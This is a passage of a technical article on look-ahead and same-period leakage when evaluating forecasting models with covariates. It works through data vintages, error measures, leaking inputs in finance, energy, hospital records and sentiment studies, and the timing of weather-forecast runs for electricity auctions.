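# Look-ahead and same-period leakage in checks of whether a predictive model uses its inputs

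## What a forecast may use, and what counts as leakage

Leakage in predictive modelling is the use of information about the target that would not legitimately be available when the prediction is made. It makes a model look better in testing than it will be in use. It can occur in a routine check of whether a model uses its inputs, in which the modeller supplies inputs with a known relation to the target and looks for an improvement in the forecasts.

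Suppose a modeller wants to check whether a model can use related series to improve its forecasts of a share index's closing level. To forecast tomorrow's level, the modeller gives the model tomorrow's closing prices for the index's member companies, and the error falls almost to zero. But the index provider computes the level from those same prices, and nobody forecasting tonight has them. The test shows at most that the model can reproduce a weighted sum from its terms, and it leaves open whether the prices available tonight would improve the forecast.

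### The forecast origin and the information set

The *target*, written Y, is the quantity to be predicted. A *covariate*, written X, is an input series other than the target's own past, and X(t) is its value for period t. The *forecast origin* is the moment t at which the forecaster must commit to a prediction. The *horizon* h is the distance from the origin to the period in question, so the forecaster at t wants Y(t+h). What the forecaster has to work with is the *information set* I(t), which contains everything that could actually be known at t. A forecast is then a function of the information set:

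Ŷ(t+h | t) = f(I(t))

In the index example h is one day, X(t+1) holds tomorrow's member prices, and X(t+1) is not in I(t).

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states the same requirement formally. A forecast is admissible only if it is measurable with respect to the information set I(t), which means roughly that it can be computed from the contents of I(t). The survey distinguishes feature leakage, where a covariate carries later information, from parametric leakage, where the model's pretraining data already included the outcomes.

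For numerical series, Xu and colleagues define the information set as all values of the target and covariates with timestamps up to the origin, plus any accompanying text. This is a convenient shorthand, but a value's timestamp can differ from the time it becomes known. Some values stamped t are not public until after t, while others, such as the dates of public holidays, are known well before their timestamps. A covariate that the modeller supplies for the period being forecast is a *known-future input*, and it is legitimate only if its values are known at the forecast origin.

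Forecasters have older terms for the same distinction. *Forecasting with regression*, a textbook chapter, calls a forecast *ex ante* if it uses only information available in advance, for example a forecast of US consumption growth for the quarters after the sample ends. An *ex post* forecast uses the covariates' observed values from the forecast period. Ex post forecasts are useful for separating the model's errors from the errors made in forecasting its covariates, but it is misleading to report an ex post score as though it were ex ante.

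### Three dates behind one timestamp

A row in an economic dataset usually carries a single date. The St. Louis Fed's *ALFRED®*, an archive of economic figures as they stood on past dates, gives an example of how much that date can hide. On 2 February 1990 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported an unemployment rate of 5.3% for January 1990. On 8 March 1996 the rate for that same January became 5.4%. A table downloaded today would show one number beside "January 1990", although three dates matter to a forecaster:

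- the reference date, when the fact was true (January 1990);
- the release date, when a figure for it first became public (2 February 1990);
- the date on which the figure took its present value (8 March 1996).

A forecaster working on 31 January 1990 had no official figure for January. A forecaster working a month later had 5.3%, and the revised figure of 5.4% did not appear until 1996. A value therefore belongs to I(t) only if it was released on or before t, and the same rule applies to each revised value. Even a value called "final" may be revised later, since a reader of the February 1990 release could not have known from it that the figure would change.

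Data downloaded with default settings may include revisions made after the forecast date. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED® versus ALFRED®* explains that most users want the most accurate information about the past that exists today. The bank's web service therefore returns today's values unless the user sets an earlier date. The FRED Blog (2021) plots three versions, or *vintages*, of the change in US employment for January 2008. The first, released on 1 February 2008, showed a loss of 17,000 jobs, and the other two date from 7 March 2008 and 5 March 2021. A test that imitates a forecaster in February 2008 needs the vintage from that month.

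These dates define the two forms of leakage that matter most for checks with covariates. *Look-ahead leakage* comes from information that arose, became public or was revised after the forecast origin. *Same-period leakage* comes from an input that shares the target's timestamp but is not known before the target. When the horizon is longer than zero, same-period leakage is a special case of look-ahead leakage. It deserves its own name because it is easy to overlook when matching dates in a row make the table look correctly aligned.

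### Measuring accuracy

The simplest measure of a numerical forecast is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome with the sign dropped. In the example that the textbook chapter *Error measures* uses, demand turns out to be 8, and forecasts of 10 and of 6 both have an absolute error of 2. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average of these over n forecasts:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |Y − Ŷ|

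An MAE has the units of the target, so it is hard to judge on its own. An error of 20 points is small for one index and large for another. Forecasters therefore compare it with the error of a *naive baseline*, a simple rule that any serious model should beat. *Some simple forecasting methods* describes two standard baselines. The last-value forecast sets Ŷ(t+h | t) = Y(t), so it predicts that future values will equal the current one. The historical-mean forecast sets every future value to the average of all past ones.

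Whether the historical mean or the last value is harder to beat depends on the series. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an open forecasting textbook, points out that the historical mean is the best possible forecast for a series that varies at random around a fixed level. The last value is usually harder to beat for a share index, which wanders without returning to a fixed level. The same chapter cites a finding by Morlidge that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts did no better than the last-value rule.

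Dividing the model's MAE by the baseline's MAE gives a *relative error*. If an index closes at 100, 102, 101 and 104 on four days, the last-value rule is wrong by 2, 1 and 3, for an MAE of 2. A model that misses by 1 each day has an MAE of 1 and a relative error of 0.5. A relative error of 1 means the model does no better than the baseline, and a value above 1 means it does worse. The model that received tomorrow's member prices would score close to 0.

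There are several ways to do this division, and they behave differently. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* objects to dividing each single error by the baseline's error on the same day, because the resulting ratios have an undefined mean and infinite variance (the baseline is sometimes almost exactly right, and the ratio explodes). A ratio of averages avoids that but needs several forecasts of the same series. The paper's alternative is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which divides the model's MAE by the average one-step error of the last-value rule on the training data:

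MASE = MAE / [ (1/(n−1)) Σ |Y(i) − Y(i−1)| ]

Here n counts the training observations and the sum runs from i = 2 to n.

Many medical models predict a yes-or-no outcome and are usually evaluated by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calculating it doesn't require a cut-off between "yes" and "no". One percentage point of AUROC is 0.01.

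### Two definitions of leakage

Much later work follows *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) in defining leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether information is legitimately available depends on what the model is for and when it will run, so one cannot tell from a column's values alone whether it leaks. The paper therefore begins from an explicit statement of the modelling goal. In forecasting, legitimacy depends mostly on whether the information belongs to I(t).

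Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises as "an artifact of the data collection, sampling, or pre-processing strategy". The relationship will not exist in the population the researcher makes a claim about, so the measured performance is usually too high.

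The definitions agree on most textbook errors but differ on less typical ones. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study of autism prediction that left out borderline cases, and they count this as leakage because the test cases no longer represent the people the claim is about. Yet it is hard to see what information the model had that it should not have had. They acknowledge that earlier work did not treat sampling bias as leakage.

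The other definition fits the index example poorly. "Spurious" is an odd word for the relation between member prices and index level, which is exact and permanent and is not an artifact of data collection. The availability definition covers the case directly. Kapoor and Narayanan put such cases in a separate category of their taxonomy, features that are not legitimate, which again depends on availability. Their example is a model of hypertension whose inputs included the patient's use of anti-hypertensive drugs. The model would not have this information for a new patient, and if the clinician already knows that the patient takes the drugs, the prediction is trivial. They do not subdivide the category, because judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the domain and the particular problem.

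The availability definition is the more useful of the two for checks that feed covariates to a model. Under this definition, whether an input counts as leakage depends on the task. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) makes a similar point about whole datasets, which can be spurious for one task and valid for another. For example, a program that calculates an index's closing level should use that day's closing prices, but using them to forecast the level the evening before would be leakage.

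A related problem can be mistaken for leakage. Doctors diagnose some illnesses by applying a consensus definition to physiological measurements. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) argues that these measurements, unlike leaking features, are legitimate inputs to a diagnostic model. But if the same measurements were also used to set the labels, the model may only recover the definition. A high score is then weak evidence of predictive skill, even though every input was available on time.

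### How common leakage has been

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields. In the version published in 2023, they found 22 such papers from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected studies. Leakage appeared in every field. They regard the count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the text of the studies, not the code or data.

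The preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gave a different total of 329 affected studies from 20 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's page of the same name had reached 648 studies, from 41 papers in 30 fields. The drop from 329 to 294 seems to come from stricter counting. The preprint counted all 62 radiology studies in one review as affected, while the list counts 16.

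Only seven of the 41 papers on that list report illegitimate features. Most of the others describe a failure to separate training and test data, or a test set that does not represent the population of interest. Reviewers may find those faults easier to see, since judging a feature requires knowing when each value became available. The imbalance matters because the standard fix for a faulty split does not stop an input from leaking.

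### Why held-out data do not reveal a leaking input

The standard remedy is to fit the model on one part of the data and score it on another. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains that the test data should indicate how well the model will do on new data because they played no part in determining the forecasts. Splitting the data guards against a model that has memorised its training cases, but it assumes that new data will contain the same columns, filled in at the same time.

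Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, write the quantity that a test is supposed to estimate as

R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

where L is the loss on one case and the average runs over the cases that the model will meet in use. Now add a leaking column Z, such as tomorrow's member prices. During training the model learns to put its weight on Z. The test rows contain Z as well, and the relation between Z and Y holds there just as it did in training. The test therefore estimates E[L(Y, f(X, Z))], and may do so very accurately. In use there is no Z. The program must put something in its place, perhaps a blank or yesterday's prices, and the loss that follows is a different quantity about which the test score says nothing.

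Repeating the same kind of test does not help. Baygin and colleagues observe that a stable estimate can still address the wrong task, and that repeating the split only reduces the variation around the wrong target. Splitting by date does not help either. A modeller who trains on the years to 2022 and tests on 2023 keeps the future out of the training rows, but each test row still includes tomorrow's prices as inputs for predicting tomorrow's index.

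Korkmaz (2026) demonstrates leakage with a small simulation in *bioLeak*, which describes leakage-auditing software for R. He simulated 40 subjects with three measurements each and kept each subject's measurements in the same fold, so that no subject appeared in both training and test data. The predictors were noise, and logistic regression reached a mean AUROC of 0.54. When he added a column containing the average of each subject's own outcomes and left the folds unchanged, the mean AUROC rose to 0.92. The folds separated subjects correctly both times, and nothing in the test indicated a problem.

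Faults in the split can have much smaller effects. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets between a clean procedure and one that let test data into the preparation or training of the model. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set raised the AUROC by 1.52 percentage points on average. Using the test labels to help choose features raised it by 1.93 points. The largest increase, 2.42 points, came from replacing each category with its average outcome, calculated with test cases included. Rescaling the inputs with test data included made almost no difference.

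Korkmaz's jump of 38 points is not strictly comparable with Sharma's modest averages. Korkmaz made the leaking column deliberately obvious and started from near chance, whereas several of Sharma's datasets had clean scores of 0.98 or more, which left little room for an increase. Sharma's benchmark also excluded temporal leakage and inputs that stand in for the label, so its averages don't show how much a leaking input can inflate a score.

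A held-out test can guard against a leaking input if its rows omit whatever will be missing from real cases. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) examines this setup in models that predict from labelled examples supplied at the time of use. The examples include a column derived from the target, but the case to be predicted lacks that column, so a model that has come to depend on it has no answer to copy.

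## Inputs that share a timestamp with the target

In a table of daily data, each row holds one day's target and the inputs with the same date. Four relations between input and target can produce rows that look alike.

| Relation | Example | Legitimate in a forecast? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The forecaster knows the input before the target | A demand forecast published the day before, used to predict electricity prices | Yes |
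| Input and target cover the same period and share a cause | Returns of two banks' shares on the day of an interest-rate decision | No |
| The input is arithmetically part of the target | Closing prices of an index's member companies | No |
| Someone recorded the input because of the outcome | A post reporting that a share fell that day | No |

A held-out score cannot tell these cases apart, so the modeller has to find out how and when each column got its values.

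### Inputs known in advance

Electricity markets have many known-future inputs besides the calendar. In a day-ahead auction, traders bid for each hour of the following day before a deadline called gate closure. By then they may have weather forecasts and the grid operator's demand forecast. *LightGTS-Cov* (2026), which presents a forecasting model for series with covariates, gives weather forecasts and pre-announced dispatch plans as examples of known-future inputs.

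A large gain from an input that shares the target's timestamp does not prove leakage. *EnergyBench* (2026), a live benchmark of day-ahead forecasts for European power markets, covers ten time series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without retraining. All ten gained from covariates aligned with gate closure, the deadline for market bids. For the seven that accept covariates directly, the relative error over all tasks fell by 44–51%. It fell by 64–73% for wind power and 53–61% for solar, because past output contains no information about tomorrow's wind or cloud. For electricity demand, the change ranged from a 13% fall to a 4% rise, because demand mostly follows daily and weekly cycles that are already in its history.

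Historical datasets often contain the weather that occurred, but a forecaster has only a prediction of it. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, measured how much this difference matters. They forecast load a day ahead under three conditions: without future covariates, with their exact future values, and with those values plus random noise. They set the size of the noise from the errors of a simple statistical model of each covariate. The table gives the mean absolute error of Chronos-2, a foundation model from Amazon, without further training.

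| Dataset | No future inputs | Exact future values | Noisy future values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 604 | 550 | 733 |
| New England | 497 | 266 | 380 |

In California, exact future values cut the error by 9%, while noisy ones raised it by 21%. A test on recorded weather would have recommended inputs that made the forecasts worse at this noise level. In New England the noisy inputs still helped, but they gave only about half the improvement of the exact ones. (The New England inputs included the operator's own day-ahead demand estimate, which a forecaster really would have.)

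The noise only roughly approximates real forecast errors, because it is unbiased and independent from hour to hour. How much the noise raises the error also depends on the model. TimesNet, a neural network that Kaljevic and colleagues trained on the California data, had an error of 698 without future inputs, 549 with exact ones and 572 with noisy ones.

A better design uses weather forecasts issued in advance, or at least reconstructions of them. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) describes a comparison of forecast and measured temperatures as model inputs over 208 days in Munich. Each heat-demand forecast used temperatures from the weather-model run that started at the preceding 12:00 UTC. A separate reference set of heat-demand forecasts, for the same days and targets, used measured temperatures.

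Benchmarks do not always make this separation. According to *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), the R²Energy benchmark uses reanalysis data (weather reconstructed afterwards from observations) instead of weather forecasts, so that every model has the same access. This makes the comparison between models fair, but every model is still scored using information about future weather that a real forecaster would not have.

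*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, may have a similar problem in some of its 100 forecasting tasks. Thirty of the tasks have covariates labelled as known over the forecast period. On the 42 tasks with covariates that vary over time, using those covariates raised Chronos-2's skill score (its average reduction in error against a seasonal baseline) from 40.9% to 47.0%. Five of the tasks predict electricity prices from day-ahead forecasts, which are legitimate inputs. But three load tasks use reconstructed weather from Renewables.ninja and also label it "known". Some of the gain may therefore depend on information that no forecaster had, though the average does not show how much.

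Software cannot determine whether an input's values were available when the forecast was made. The forecasting library Darts distinguishes past covariates, observed up to the start of the forecast, from future covariates, known up to its end. *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2026) states that Darts prevents leakage by automatically aligning both with the target. This alignment does keep past covariates out of the forecast period, but the user decides which columns to declare as future covariates, and a column of measured temperatures looks much the same as a column of predicted ones.

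### Two series with a common cause

Let X and Y be the daily returns of two banks' shares, which react to the same news. Suppose that both follow a standard normal distribution, that their correlation within a day is 0.8, and that different days are independent. Then

Y = 0.8X + 0.6Z

where Z is standard normal and independent of X. Someone who knows today's X should guess that Y has the same sign. To see how often this works, treat X and Z as the coordinates of a point in the plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. X and Y have different signs only if it lies in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(0.8), or 36.9 degrees. The two wedges cover 20.5% of the full circle, so the guess is right with probability

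1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 79.5%.

With yesterday's X, the probability is 50%, because yesterday's X is independent of today's Y. The best estimate of Y from same-day X is 0.8X, and its mean absolute error is 0.6 times that of always predicting the average. The best estimate from yesterday's X has the same mean absolute error as always predicting the average.

The 79.5% correctly measures association and would reappear on any set of held-out days. However, a forecaster can't achieve it the evening before, because X isn't known yet. The forecaster could use a prediction of X instead, as one might with weather, but X is unpredictable in this example, so that wouldn't improve any model's forecasts.

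### A real lead hidden by daily totals

A strong same-day correlation can also arise when the input comes first. Suppose Y repeats X exactly one hour later, and X is white noise, with independent hourly values of equal variance. With hourly data, a forecaster can predict the next hour's Y perfectly from the current hour's X.

Now add up both series by day. A day's total of Y contains 23 of the 24 hourly values in that day's total of X, plus the last value from the day before. Since every hourly value has the same variance, the correlations are

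- with the same day's X: 23/24 ≈ 0.958
- with the previous day's X: 1/24 ≈ 0.042

If the hourly values are normally distributed, the same day's total predicts the direction of Y correctly 90.8% of the time and the previous day's total 51.3%, by the formula used for the two banks. In daily data, a real one-hour lead therefore looks almost entirely like a same-period link. A lead of k hours (up to 24) gives a correlation of (24 − k)/24 with the same day's total and k/24 with the previous day's, so a six-hour lead would give 0.75 and 0.25.

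A high same-day correlation between X and the target that nearly vanishes at a one-day lag can occur whether X usefully leads the target within the day or doesn't lead it at all. Finer timestamps can distinguish these cases. But if the forecaster must commit a day ahead, the target day's total of X is still unavailable, and using it is still leakage.

Closing prices from markets in different time zones can also cause leakage, because prices with the same date may be hours apart. In winter, Tokyo closes at 15:30 local time (06:30 UTC) and New York closes at 16:00 local time (21:00 UTC), fourteen and a half hours later. A forecast of New York's Wednesday close can legitimately use Tokyo's Wednesday close if the forecaster commits to it after 06:30 UTC. Using New York's Wednesday close to forecast Tokyo's Wednesday close is leakage, because the latest New York close available by then is Tuesday's.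 Delaying every foreign series by a day would prevent this leakage, but it would also discard the legitimate same-day information from Tokyo.

### Inputs that contain the target

Some arithmetic links are easier to miss than the one between member prices and a share index. Suppose a data provider supplies a seven-day moving average A(t), stamped with the last of its seven days. The model already has the six earlier values of the target, so the missing one follows:

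Y(t) = 7A(t) − [Y(t−1) + … + Y(t−6)]

A model that fits linear relations can learn this rule from examples. Researchers sometimes deliberately supply an exact same-time copy of the target to confirm that a model uses its future covariates at all, as in *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026).

Leakage is harder to detect when an input is only one part of the target. Suppose an index averages the returns of 25 shares, and those returns are normal, independent and equally variable. Each share then has a correlation of 0.2 with the index, and its same-day return predicts the index's direction correctly 56.4% of the time. Most modellers would be suspicious of a perfect score, but in finance 56% could pass for a modest real discovery.

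### Inputs recorded because of the outcome

In hospital data, a row often represents a whole admission, so everything in it appears to date from the same moment. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes temporal leaks, which use future data to predict past events, from outcome leaks, which put information about the outcome into the predictors. Diagnostic codes can cause both. Hospitals assign International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes largely for billing, may revise them during the stay, and finalise them only after discharge.

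Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how well diagnostic codes alone would predict death in hospital, without vital signs, laboratory results or medications. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of emergency and intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 to 2019. Their data covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients, and 8,417 of the admissions (2.0%) ended in death. They split the data by date of admission and removed from the test set anyone who also appeared in the training set.

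Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976 on the test set, and two tree-based methods, random forest and XGBoost, reached 0.971 and 0.973. Published models that used the same data with many more kinds of input scored lower.

The most influential codes explain why, since brain death is practically the outcome itself, and codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders often reflect a decision doctors made because they expected the patient to die. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. The largest odds ratio, 390, was for bleeding around the brain with deep coma, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 29 to 5,284. XGBoost relied most on the code for a do-not-resuscitate order, and the random forest on the code for palliative care.

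More strangely, the code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important for XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document minor conditions when a patient is fairly stable, so the code signals a low risk.

To see how often researchers use such codes, they then searched for studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor MIMIC-III, sorted them by citations per year, and worked down the list until they had 100 prediction models. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used ICD codes as inputs, which the documentation of both databases warns against.

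The experiment does not show how much of the 0.97 is due to leakage. MIMIC does not record when each code became known, so the experiment could not include a comparison model trained only on diagnoses available at admission. Some influential codes, such as the one for a ruptured abdominal aneurysm, may well describe why the patient came in. The count of 37 shows that studies used the codes, but not how much their scores depended on them. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, but acknowledge that they have no evidence for this.

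Keeping only the codes flagged as present on admission does not reliably prevent leakage, because coders assign that flag in hindsight, after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend the safer course of choosing the moment of prediction first, then using only data that the record system had already stored by that moment. Codes from earlier admissions can qualify if nobody edited them afterwards.

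*A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) warns about posts such as "AAPL surged 5% into the close". A model that receives this post as an input for the same day's return can read the return from the text instead of predicting it. People also keep posting for days after an event such as an earnings announcement, so a random split can place later reactions among the inputs for an earlier day.

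### Same-day and next-day sentiment

In studies of sentiment and share prices, a one-day difference in timing can change the results a lot. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria*, by Aravinthakshan, Srivastava and Nandwani (2026), is the most recent of these studies. They collected 70,500 messages from X about companies facing securities class actions and scored how negative each message was with five tools. They then correlated each day's average score with the company's abnormal return, the part of its return that the wider market does not explain.

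All five tools had a significant negative correlation with same-day returns. The strongest was −0.097, from Twitter-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on tweets, when it sorted messages into three classes. Its correlation with the next day's return was −0.006. The correlation weakened less for FinBERT, a model pretrained on financial news (from −0.067 for same-day returns to −0.047 for next-day returns), and for a graded score from Anthropic's Claude Haiku (from −0.082 to −0.038). On the days that all five tools could score, the correlation for Twitter-RoBERTa's graded score weakened only from −0.072 to −0.056.

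The remaining next-day association is weak evidence that sentiment leads returns. Aravinthakshan and colleagues ran a placebo test relating each day's sentiment to returns on earlier days, which should find no association if sentiment only precedes returns. The test failed because low returns also preceded negative messages. News accounts had the strongest association of any account type (−0.261), which fits the idea that both prices and messages respond to news.

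*LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (Kilian and Kleffmann, 2026) studied 623,360 Reddit posts and comments about GameStop, AMC and Nokia. For AMC, the composite sentiment index correlated strongly with same-day returns, but the correlation reversed at the next lag. Across all three companies and all indicators, the AUROC for predicting the direction of the next day's return was between 0.46 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

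Inputs can overlap with the target even when the target is a next-day return. Kilian and Kleffmann grouped posts by calendar day, without converting time zones or cutting off at the market's close. Wednesday's return runs from Tuesday's close to Wednesday's close, so a post from late Tuesday evening falls inside the period whose return it is supposed to predict. For this reason, they say their results should not be read as strict real-time forecasts.

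*A Sentiment Analysis Approach to the Prediction of Market Volatility* (Deveikyte, Geman and colleagues, 2020), an older study, has the sharpest contrast between same-day and next-day correlations. It scored the sentiment of 969,753 headlines from 2019 about companies in the FTSE 100, an index of large British shares. The correlation between negative sentiment and the index's return was −0.451 on the same day and −0.018 on the next (p = 0.83). The study also used Granger tests, which check whether one series' past improves forecasts of another beyond what the other's own past provides. These tests found no reliable lead from sentiment to returns, but suggested that returns lead negative sentiment. The same-day correlation cannot support the abstract's claim that headline sentiment could serve as a signal to predict returns.

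By contrast, volatility (the variability of returns) correlated with negative headlines almost as strongly on the next day, at 0.235, as on the same day, at 0.249. This does not establish that headlines predict volatility, because Deveikyte and colleagues calculated volatility over a window of several days. If the window moves forward one day at a time, as is usual, consecutive values share most of their data, so almost anything that correlates with today's volatility will also correlate with tomorrow's. A fair test would measure whether headlines improve a prediction of tomorrow's volatility that already uses today's.

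Several mechanisms could explain why the result is weaker for next-day returns than for same-day returns. News may move prices and sentiment together, posts may report price moves, or sentiment may lead prices by an hour, which daily totals would hide. Moving an input back by one period is still a useful test because it removes the same-day value, which the forecaster would not have had.

### When the task is to estimate the present

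Many good models are designed to use inputs that share a timestamp with the target. In nowcasting, economists use this month's data to estimate this month's output before the official figure appears. Engineers use a working sensor's readings to fill a gap left by a broken sensor over the same period.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't require a different rule. In nowcasting the horizon is zero, and the input X(t) is legitimate if it is in the information set I(t) and Y(t) is not yet. On 31 January 1990, for example, the official US unemployment rate for January was still two days from release. Anyone estimating it that day could properly use January data that other sources had already published. An analyst filling a gap in old sensor data can also use readings from after the gap, because those readings are available by then and the missing values are still unknown.

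In the example of the two banks, someone who sees X but not Y can use a model with same-day X to estimate Y with 0.6 times the error of the historical mean. This result does not show that the model can predict tomorrow's Y. The claim should state when someone will make the estimate and which inputs will exist by then, and the test should withhold everything else. In medicine, Ramadan and colleagues ask for a similar short statement with each published model, giving the source and assumed timing of every class of variable.

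The baseline should change too. For a three-hour gap in a temperature record, a straight line between the readings on either side is a stronger baseline than the last value before the gap. For a nowcast, the baselines should include any other estimate that is already public.

Even when its inputs are available in time, an estimate may not be useful. Once all the member prices are known, a program can calculate the index without a model. If only 20 of 25 prices have arrived, estimating the rest is a real task. Similarly, a hospital could use diagnostic codes after discharge to find records with wrongly entered outcomes. An AUROC of 0.97 might be relevant to that job, but it would not be evidence that the model could give a warning before discharge.

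## Inputs that were published or revised after the forecast was due

An input's timestamp does not show when its value was published or revised, as with the unemployment figures for January 1990. A cleaning step can also compute a value partly from later observations. Checking only that every input's date precedes the target's date will miss all of these problems.

### Revised figures in macroeconomics

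Economists have studied data revisions since at least the 1950s. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, gave the field a standard collection of vintages. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia hosts the collection, which contains US data as they stood in the middle of each quarter from November 1965 onwards. It took years to build, partly because old publications often included revisions without the dates they became public.

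Revisions can be large. *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Stark and Croushore, 2001) gives the example of US real output growth in the first quarter of 1977. The first release put it at 5.2%, but the revised figure was 9.6% by February 1981 and 5.0% by May 2000. If a test used the February 1981 data to forecast the second quarter of 1977, the model would receive 9.6% as an input, whereas forecasters at the time had 5.2%.

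The effect on a forecast depends on how heavily the model weights recent values. If it predicts the next value from the last two, with weights φ₁ and φ₂, then

change in forecast = φ₁ × (revision to the last value) + φ₂ × (revision to the value before it)

A two-point revision to the last value moves the forecast by 1.8 points when φ₁ = 0.9, but by only 0.4 points when φ₁ = 0.2. Inflation is more persistent than output growth, so Stark and Croushore expected revisions to matter more for inflation forecasts.

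Stark and Croushore tested this with a model that predicts each series from its own last four values. They measured the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight than the MAE does. For inflation one quarter ahead, the error was 1.35 points with the revised data of August 1999 and 1.73 with the data available at the time. For output growth, the two errors were almost equal, at 3.63 and 3.61. These comparisons also used different versions of the target, so the inflation gap partly reflects revisions to the target. But when they scored both sets of inflation forecasts against the same version, revised inputs still gave the lower error in every subperiod.

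A fictional example shows how revised data can make a model look more accurate than it would have been at the time. An analyst named Frank Forecaster finds a published model with errors of 4.85 points for output growth and 1.90 for inflation over 1975–1979. He tests his own model on revised data, gets errors of 4.36 and 1.53, and concludes that his model is better. He later learns that the two models are the same and that the published errors came from running the model on the data available at the time.

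Using data vintages can prevent leakage in a model's training as well as in its test. *MACROCAST* (2026) describes a forecasting model fine-tuned on artificial series. These were simulated from econometric models fitted only to real-time releases, so revised values never enter the fine-tuning.

### Forecasts labelled by their issue time

Weather-based forecasts have a similar problem with dates. *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, by Abdelkrim Alfalah of Goldsmiths, University of London, measures it for electricity auctions in Great Britain. Models of electricity prices often use forecasts of wind output, solar output and demand, which a data vendor derives from weather models. The weather models start at fixed hours, typically 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC. Each start produces one forecast *run*, with three times attached:

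- the *issue time*, when the weather model started, which also serves as the run's label in the archive;
- the *publication time*, when clients could first see the run;
- the *finalisation time*, after which its values no longer changed.

The median delay from issue to publication ranged from 2.75 to 6.7 hours, depending on the weather model. Runs took up to another 2.7 hours to become final, because the vendor kept updating them as more of the weather model's output arrived.

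Alfalah collected these times for 128,656 runs from ten weather-model configurations, covering delivery days from January 2022 to September 2026. The study compares them with the closing times, or gates, of two auctions on the day before delivery. The day-ahead auction closes at 09:50 UK time and the first intraday auction at 17:30.

Someone reconstructing what a trader knew must choose one run per weather model for each auction. Let g be the true gate and Δ the action margin, the time a trader needs between receiving a forecast and submitting a bid. The study compares three rules, each of which picks the most recently issued run r that meets a condition:

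- Naive rule: r = arg max { issue(r) : issue(r) ≤ g′ }
- Publication rule: r = arg max { issue(r) : publication(r) ≤ g − Δ }
- Finalisation rule: r = arg max { issue(r) : finalisation(r) ≤ g − Δ }

Here g′ is the gate with its UK clock time read as UTC all year. The naive rule matches the easiest query to write, "the latest run issued before the gate". The publication rule excludes runs that nobody could have seen, but it may still supply the wrong values, because the archive keeps only the final version of each run. The finalisation rule also avoids these wrong values, although it sometimes rejects a run that traders could have used.

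### One summer auction

In summer, the day-ahead auction closes at 09:50 British Summer Time (08:50 UTC). With the median delays, the vendor publishes the 06:00 UTC run of ICON, the German weather service's global model, at about 08:46 UTC and finalises it at about 09:40 UTC. The midnight run has been final since about 03:40 UTC.

| Rule | Run selected (UTC) | Age at the gate | Archived values final at the gate? |
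| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 06:00 | 2 h 50 min | No |
| Publication, no margin | 06:00 | 2 h 50 min | No |
| Publication, 15-minute margin | 00:00 | 8 h 50 min | Yes |
| Finalisation, no margin | 00:00 | 8 h 50 min | Yes |
| Finalisation, gate misread as 09:50 UTC | 06:00 | 2 h 50 min | No |

The 06:00 run is published four minutes before the gate closes, so a trader who needs five minutes to act must use a forecast that is six hours older.

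The last row shows that even a careful rule can fail because of a clock error. UK time equals UTC in winter but is an hour ahead in summer. Misreading the gate as UTC made the finalisation rule select an ICON run that was not yet final on 94.6% of summer days, and made the publication rule select an unpublished run of GFS, the US global model, on 98.9%.

### How often the naive rule looked ahead

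For six of the ten configurations, Alfalah found a gate at which the naive rule almost always looked ahead. On over 99% of days, it picked a run that the vendor had not yet published. (Two of the six had data only from 2026.) For GFS at the day-ahead gate, the rule selected such a run on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days. The 06:00 run usually came out at about 09:33 UTC, 17 minutes before the winter gate and 43 minutes after the summer one.

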